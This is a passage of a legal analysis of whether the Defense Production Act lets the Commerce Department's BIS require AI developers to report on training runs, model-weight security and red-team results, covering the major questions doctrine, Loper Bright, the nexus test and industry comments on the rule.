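But the C-17 suppliers were already connected to a military program. BIS generally refused to exempt companies that had served Boeing or the Air Force since 2012, even if they did not know of any C-17 work. It did exempt some companies that made generic products and had served neither. An AI developer with no defense customers would look more like the exempted companies, so the government would have to rely on what the developer might supply in the future.

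The C-17 study is also a poor comparison for tests of dangerous abilities. A supplier's spending on locks and firewalls affects whether it can deliver parts safely. The AI equivalent is a company's spending to protect its training runs and model weights. But a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon concerns what an outsider might do with the finished product. Such tests can be part of production, because the results affect which safeguards AI developers build, but the study does not show that the government may collect those results.

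Bullock and colleagues also cited a White House council's list of critical and emerging technologies, which included next-generation AI and safe AI. The list is useful evidence that officials saw AI as a security matter before Biden's order. However, it covers technologies that are "potentially significant" to national security, whereas the Act lets the president designate a technology as "essential to the national defense". Section 4.2 made no such designation, though one would have strengthened the legal basis for the reporting requirement.

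### Whether BIS's reasons can cure the order's breadth

BIS published the readiness argument more than seven months after sending out its survey, and after the states had complained that the government had not disclosed how it would use the information. The White House had described the requirement differently in October 2023, saying the measures would make AI systems safe, secure and trustworthy "before companies make them public", according to Shaw. That purpose sounds more like product safety than defense planning.

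Even so, Section 705 does not require national defense to be the government's only purpose. If the military needs to know whether a model is reliable, that information is useful for national defense even if the president also wants to protect consumers. BIS's explanation could therefore resolve much of the order's vagueness.

The national defense rationale could not justify questions unrelated to readiness. BIS added an open-ended topic to the three in Biden's order, and also proposed that its questions "must address, but may not be limited to" those four. With that wording, BIS could have defended the program as an industrial survey and then used it to collect almost anything about a model. A better rule would have limited every question to the supply, reliability or security of models for national defense, or to a specific threat that the government was preparing to meet.

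### Four reports under the readiness argument

A count of developers and large computing clusters has the strongest connection to national defense. It measures industrial capacity, as ordinary surveys do, and would help officials decide whether the defense industry depends on too few suppliers. Much of the information is about physical equipment, so it fits even Mehra's reading of the Act.

Reports on the security of model weights are nearly as easy to defend. The readiness argument directly covers sabotage, since altering the weights of a model used in a military product makes that product less reliable. Stealing a copy of the weights leaves the American supply intact but may give an adversary the same abilities, so theft falls under the part of the argument about adversaries.

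At the 2024 hearing, Mace raised a practical objection to collecting this information, citing a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports could become a target list for foreign spies and hackers. The collection would be harder to call "appropriate" if BIS could not keep the reports safe. BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to store it.

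Red-team results on biological weapons fit the definition of national defense well, because it includes preventing terrorist attacks, as part of homeland security, and preparing for them, as part of emergency preparedness. Mehra objected to using the Act against speculative threats, but prevention and preparation have to begin before an attack. The results' connection to industry is weaker, because a finding that a model can help a novice make a pathogen is little evidence of whether American companies can supply the military.

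BIS could strengthen the connection between safety reporting and national defense by using AI test results to plan production. According to Levin, Biden authorized the Department of Health and Human Services in December 2023 to use Title III to expand production of essential medicines and medical countermeasures. Test results could help officials decide which countermeasures to fund. If officials used the results only to judge whether a model was safe to release, the reporting would be closer to general AI regulation.

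A report on biased outputs would usually fall outside the Act's definition of national defense. If a developer found that its model rated identical job applications differently depending on the applicant's name, that could be a serious civil rights problem, but it would not normally affect military production, terrorism or critical infrastructure. The finding would be relevant if the same flaw made a defense product unreliable, for example by causing an image-recognition system to misidentify some groups of people more often.

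The example is hypothetical but plausible. BIS's definition of red-teaming included the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", although BIS did not list bias as a separate reporting topic. A company might therefore have had to report tests for such outputs even if they had no defense use. The states' fear that officials would use the requirement to influence what models say is most convincing here, and BIS could have reduced it by removing that phrase from the definition.

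### Mehra's version of a lawful AI order

Mehra did not argue that the Act excludes AI. She thought a president could lawfully use it if an order had a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, addressed specific and identifiable threats, and relied on measures tied to tangible defense needs. General worries about technological competition would not be enough. She gave three examples:

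- funding autonomous weapons or AI tools for battlefield decisions;
- protecting the supply chains of AI hardware that matters to defense, such as semiconductors;
- requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, including cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure.

The last of these would intrude on developers more than Biden's requirement did, because Mehra would let the president tell companies how to train their models, while Biden asked only for information. Section 705 could not support that, so the president would have to find the authority elsewhere in the Act. Such an instruction would raise the same doubts as an order to retrain Claude.

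Mehra also suggested that Trump could require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. This is close to what Biden required on cybersecurity and red-team testing. She therefore disagrees with Biden over those reports mostly about the reasons a president gives and how closely the questions fit those reasons. A survey limited to computing capacity, the security of model weights and tests relevant to a named foreign threat could satisfy most of her conditions.

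## How a court would judge the requirement

A company that challenged the reporting requirement in court would probably have relied on the major questions doctrine, the *Loper Bright* decision and older cases on presidential orders. All three concern whether Congress gave the president this power, but they differ in how much a court should defer to the government.

### The major questions doctrine

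Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly authorized it. A plausible reading of a vague phrase is not enough. According to Mehra, judges should hesitate if the claimed power is either unusual in its history and scope or of great "economic and political significance".

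The Supreme Court's opinions in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, describe the main earlier examples. The table compares those examples with the BIS proposal.

| Case or rule | Words in the statute | Power the government claimed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction moratorium (2021) | Rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Halting evictions nationwide | Nearly $50 billion |
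| Workplace vaccination (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Vaccine mandate | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Moving the country away from coal power | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| Student loans (2023) | "waive or modify" | Canceling debt | $430 billion |
| Tariffs (2026) | "regulate ... importation" | Tariffs of any size on any country | $4 trillion in projected deficit reduction |
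| BIS proposal (2024) | "require such reports" | Quarterly reports on AI training and clusters | 5,000 hours of work a year |

The government lost all five cases. The BIS proposal differs from them because the statute names exactly what BIS wanted to do and the cost is small.

BIS gave no separate dollar estimate for those 5,000 hours, which up to 15 companies would have shared. It said only, in the Federal Register, that the extra work did not require a change to the cost estimate for its existing survey program. At an assumed $500 an hour, the total would be $2.5 million a year. The eviction moratorium involved about 20,000 times as much money, so the rule would be far smaller than anything the Court has treated as a major question, even if BIS underestimated the work tenfold. BIS classed the proposal as a "significant regulatory action", but that label concerns White House review of draft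 rules, and a rule can receive it without large costs.

Mehra thought the doctrine might still apply. She had no dollar figures either, but argued that companies would need specialized staff and compliance systems, and that the work could delay products and put American firms at a disadvantage. As evidence of political significance, she noted that legislators in 45 states had introduced 694 AI bills in 2024, 80 of which became law. To her, this showed that Congress had yet to address the subject.

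The argument about delay is weak, because BIS did not propose to make companies wait for approval before training or releasing a model. The number of bills is not strong evidence either. The count covers AI bills of every kind and shows that AI is politically important, but the doctrine concerns the importance of the power an agency claims. Opponents would have a better argument if Congress had repeatedly refused to create a similar reporting duty, as it had refused to enact a program like the one in *West Virginia*.

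A better objection is that the requirement was new. In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts found it "telling" that no president had used the emergency law to impose tariffs in the law's half century. Before Biden, no president appears to have used section 705 to collect safety test results from an industry indefinitely. But the government had used it for industry surveys for decades, including one of the AI sector, so only the duration of the reporting and the subject of some questions were new.

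Defenders can also answer that the rule would have collected information without restricting anything. An opponent could reply that the political stakes look larger than that, since even Bullock (2024), who supported the rule, called it "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models" in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. However, the major questions doctrine probably does not apply to the reports themselves. Any later restriction would need its own legal authority, and a court could apply the doctrine to it then.

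### Presidents and national security

Courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to agency rules, and in January 2025 Mehra said only that it was "not inconceivable" they would extend it to executive orders. A year later, Roberts applied it to tariffs that Trump had imposed himself. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

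Even so, a fourth justice, Kavanaugh, accepts that the doctrine can bind a president. In his 2025 concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, he wrote that in domestic matters, courts presume Congress has not let the president issue major rules unless it clearly says so. He also regarded a grant of power to an executive agency as, in effect, a grant to the president. The distinction between the president and an agency matters little for the reporting requirement, because BIS would have issued the binding rule.

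The doctrine's application to national security is less settled. In the same concurrence, Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy, where Congress usually intends to give the president flexibility. No other justice joined that concurrence, but Thomas and Alito joined his dissent in the tariff case, which argued for a foreign affairs exception. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) also sided with Kavanaugh.

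Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the power to impose them in peacetime to Congress alone. He accepted that Congress may want to give the president substantial flexibility in many national security matters, so he left room for a different result in another case, but he allowed no exception for emergencies. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) concluded that litigants could use this point against other powers based on a crisis, including national security powers. The firm thought measures that raise revenue were especially vulnerable, but the reporting requirement does not raise revenue.

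The doctrine could also cause problems for the Pentagon. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, warned that the Defense Production Act contains exactly the kind of broad language that the Court has found unclear. Ward heads the Pentagon's Industrial Base Division and was writing in a National Defense University journal. In his hypothetical, the president orders defense contractors in 2027 to make new weapons before filling some foreign orders, and their lawsuits delay the mobilization for months or years. He doubted that a court would readily treat a multibillion-dollar order against a major American company as a national security matter.

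Ward was concerned about compulsory production on a huge scale. He inferred from the Court's past cases that a cost of $50 billion might be enough to invoke the doctrine, though he admitted that a dollar threshold is a major oversimplification. His argument gives a company much more reason to fight a Title I order than a request for reports.

The government would also have difficulty claiming a national security exception for AI reporting. To bring safety reports within the Act, it needs the broad definition of national defense, which includes critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. The more it relies on those civilian subjects, the less the program resembles the military and diplomatic decisions Kavanaugh had in mind.

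A company could also raise a related constitutional objection, that section 705 is so open-ended that Congress gave away its power to make law. This objection would probably fail under the main holding of *Consumers' Research*. The Court rejected a similar attack on the Federal Communications Commission's power to decide how much telecommunications companies pay into a fund for phone and internet service, because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits for the commission to follow. Section 705 also has a stated purpose and limits, and a power to require reports is narrower than a power to require payments.

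### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, under the *Chevron* rule, an agency won if the statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading of it was reasonable. Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, illustrated the rule with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and manufacturers argued that motors of one to three horsepower were not small. A court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the standards. Since *Loper Bright* in June 2024, a judge hearing the same dispute would have to decide whether the best reading of the phrase covers those motors.

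Judges still consider the agency's view, but only as far as they find it persuasive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), that view deserves particular respect if the agency adopted it at about the time Congress passed the law. In *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026), Mulvey and Pepson add that consistency over time also matters, and that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that judges generally review an agency's interpretation afresh. Both work for Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the BIS rule, and Mulvey represented the challengers in *Loper Bright*.

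These considerations support BIS's case for a one-time survey more than its case for an ongoing reporting requirement. BIS has used section 705 for surveys for decades, but it did not propose indefinite AI reporting until 2024, more than 20 years after Congress added the sentence on industry studies.

Congress can still give officials discretion after *Loper Bright*. When a statute does so, a court checks that the agency stayed within the limits of its power and explained its decision rationally. Bullock expected this before the ruling and gave the example of a law letting the Commerce Department define "frontier model" at its discretion.

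Section 705 contains such a grant, since it lets the president seek information that is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion". Those words matter more after the tariff ruling, in which six justices contrasted the emergency law with an older trade statute that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary". They said the emergency law did not contain "such sweeping, discretion-conferring language".

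The president has discretion only over whether information is necessary or appropriate. That would help BIS defend requiring quarterly rather than annual reports, or asking for six months of plans. A judge would decide independently what "national defense" means and whether a permanent reporting program counts as an industry study, and those questions are harder for BIS. The House bill to renew the Act would remove the grant of discretion.

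Kaushik was therefore right, soon after *Loper Bright*, to call the requirement open to challenge, but a challenge would not necessarily succeed. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told FedScoop that agencies would face more challenges "even if the challenges aren't meritorious". Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania expected agency lawyers to advise more caution as a result. The cautious course for BIS would have been to keep the reports similar to an ordinary industrial survey.

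### The nexus test and *Youngstown*

Mehra also proposed asking whether an order has a clear "nexus", or connection, to the purposes of the law, a test that does not depend on a program's size. She took it from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. President Clinton had told agencies not to contract with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, relying on a procurement law that let him act "as he shall deem necessary". That wording is at least as broad as section 705's. According to Mehra, the court still required a clear nexus, and it was not enough that the order might save the government money.

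Under this test, the government would have to show how the reports help make goods and services available for national defense. Mehra thought a general claim that the reports reduce the misuse of AI would not be enough. BIS's readiness argument provides that link for questions about computing capacity and security, but not for an open-ended question about other safety matters.

The test is probably easier to pass than Mehra suggested. The court struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labor law, not because it lacked a nexus. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the same court had upheld President Carter's wage and price standards for contractors under the same procurement law, because it found that they were connected closely enough to economical purchasing. Section 705 also provides part of the nexus, because Congress named industry studies as a proper use of the power.

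Mehra cited *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) to show that courts do not blindly accept a president's view of his own powers. In that case, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Ward went further and treated *Youngstown* as a ruling on the outer limits of the Defense Production Act. But Truman had justified the seizure by claiming power under the Constitution, not the Act.

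Biden, by contrast, claimed authority from Congress. Under Justice Robert Jackson's influential concurrence in *Youngstown*, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. Biden's claim to that power depends on whether the text of section 705 covers the reports. If it does not, he would have had little constitutional power of his own to demand them from private companies.

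Mehra expected judges to be more lenient if Trump ordered the security disclosures she had suggested. She relied on *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Court deferred to the president on limits on who could enter the country. That comparison looks weaker since the tariff decision, in which Roberts refused to relax the major questions doctrine just because tariffs affect foreign relations. A duty on American companies to report on their own products is mainly domestic, whichever president imposes it. Describing the threat as foreign might strengthen the nexus but would not guarantee deference.

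### Why no court ruled

No company appears to have sued over the requirement. Mehra was still discussing judicial review as a possibility in January 2025, and Ward reported six months later that there was almost no case law on the Act as a whole.

In October 2024, Bullock predicted that a lawsuit was unlikely. The challenger would probably have had to be a leading AI developer, because those were the companies that would have to report. Their public comments on the proposed rule showed little sign of wanting to fight it. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of the information. OpenAI asked BIS to request only standardized information relevant to national security and to restrict how it used the answers. Neither objected to mandatory reporting in principle, and both had already promised to share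 similar information voluntarily.

The strongest opposition came from groups that did not develop such models. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called on BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that AI was not an emergency, that the reporting would continue indefinitely and that the government would put proprietary information at risk. In a separate statement from Americans for Prosperity, the foundation's analyst Thomas Kimbrell said it was seeking transparency about the administration's authority to use the Act in "such a novel way".

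Business groups focused on the details of the requirement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) did not dispute BIS's legal authority. After surveying its members, it said BIS had underestimated the work, which would involve teams responsible for computing, modeling, testing, business forecasts and legal advice. It recommended annual reports and asked BIS to keep them confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

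The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024) took a similar position. It accepted that BIS had a role under the Act but wanted less frequent reports and questions "narrowly tailored" to national defense. It also warned that email was not a safe way to send such sensitive information. Its comments suggest that BIS's earlier survey had asked about pausing development and the role of outside evaluators. A question about when a company would pause has less to do with industrial capacity than one about its computing clusters, so it would have been more vulnerable to a nexus challenge.

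Some wanted a narrower rule, but the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* welcomed the reports as a way to learn whether AI innovation was meeting military needs. It suggested regular meetings between BIS and the Pentagon's AI office. These meetings would also have given BIS better evidence that it was using the reports for national defense.

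The fact that the companies did not sue is only weak evidence that the requirement was lawful. A company can doubt an agency's authority and still prefer to negotiate, especially when complying costs much less than suing the government.

Timing also made a ruling less likely. BIS never finalized the rule, so no company had quarterly reporting duties to challenge. The Federal Register notice also refers to companies that had already completed the January 2024 survey. Bullock expected BIS to put an amended version into effect soon, unless the next administration changed course. Trump revoked the underlying order less than three months later.
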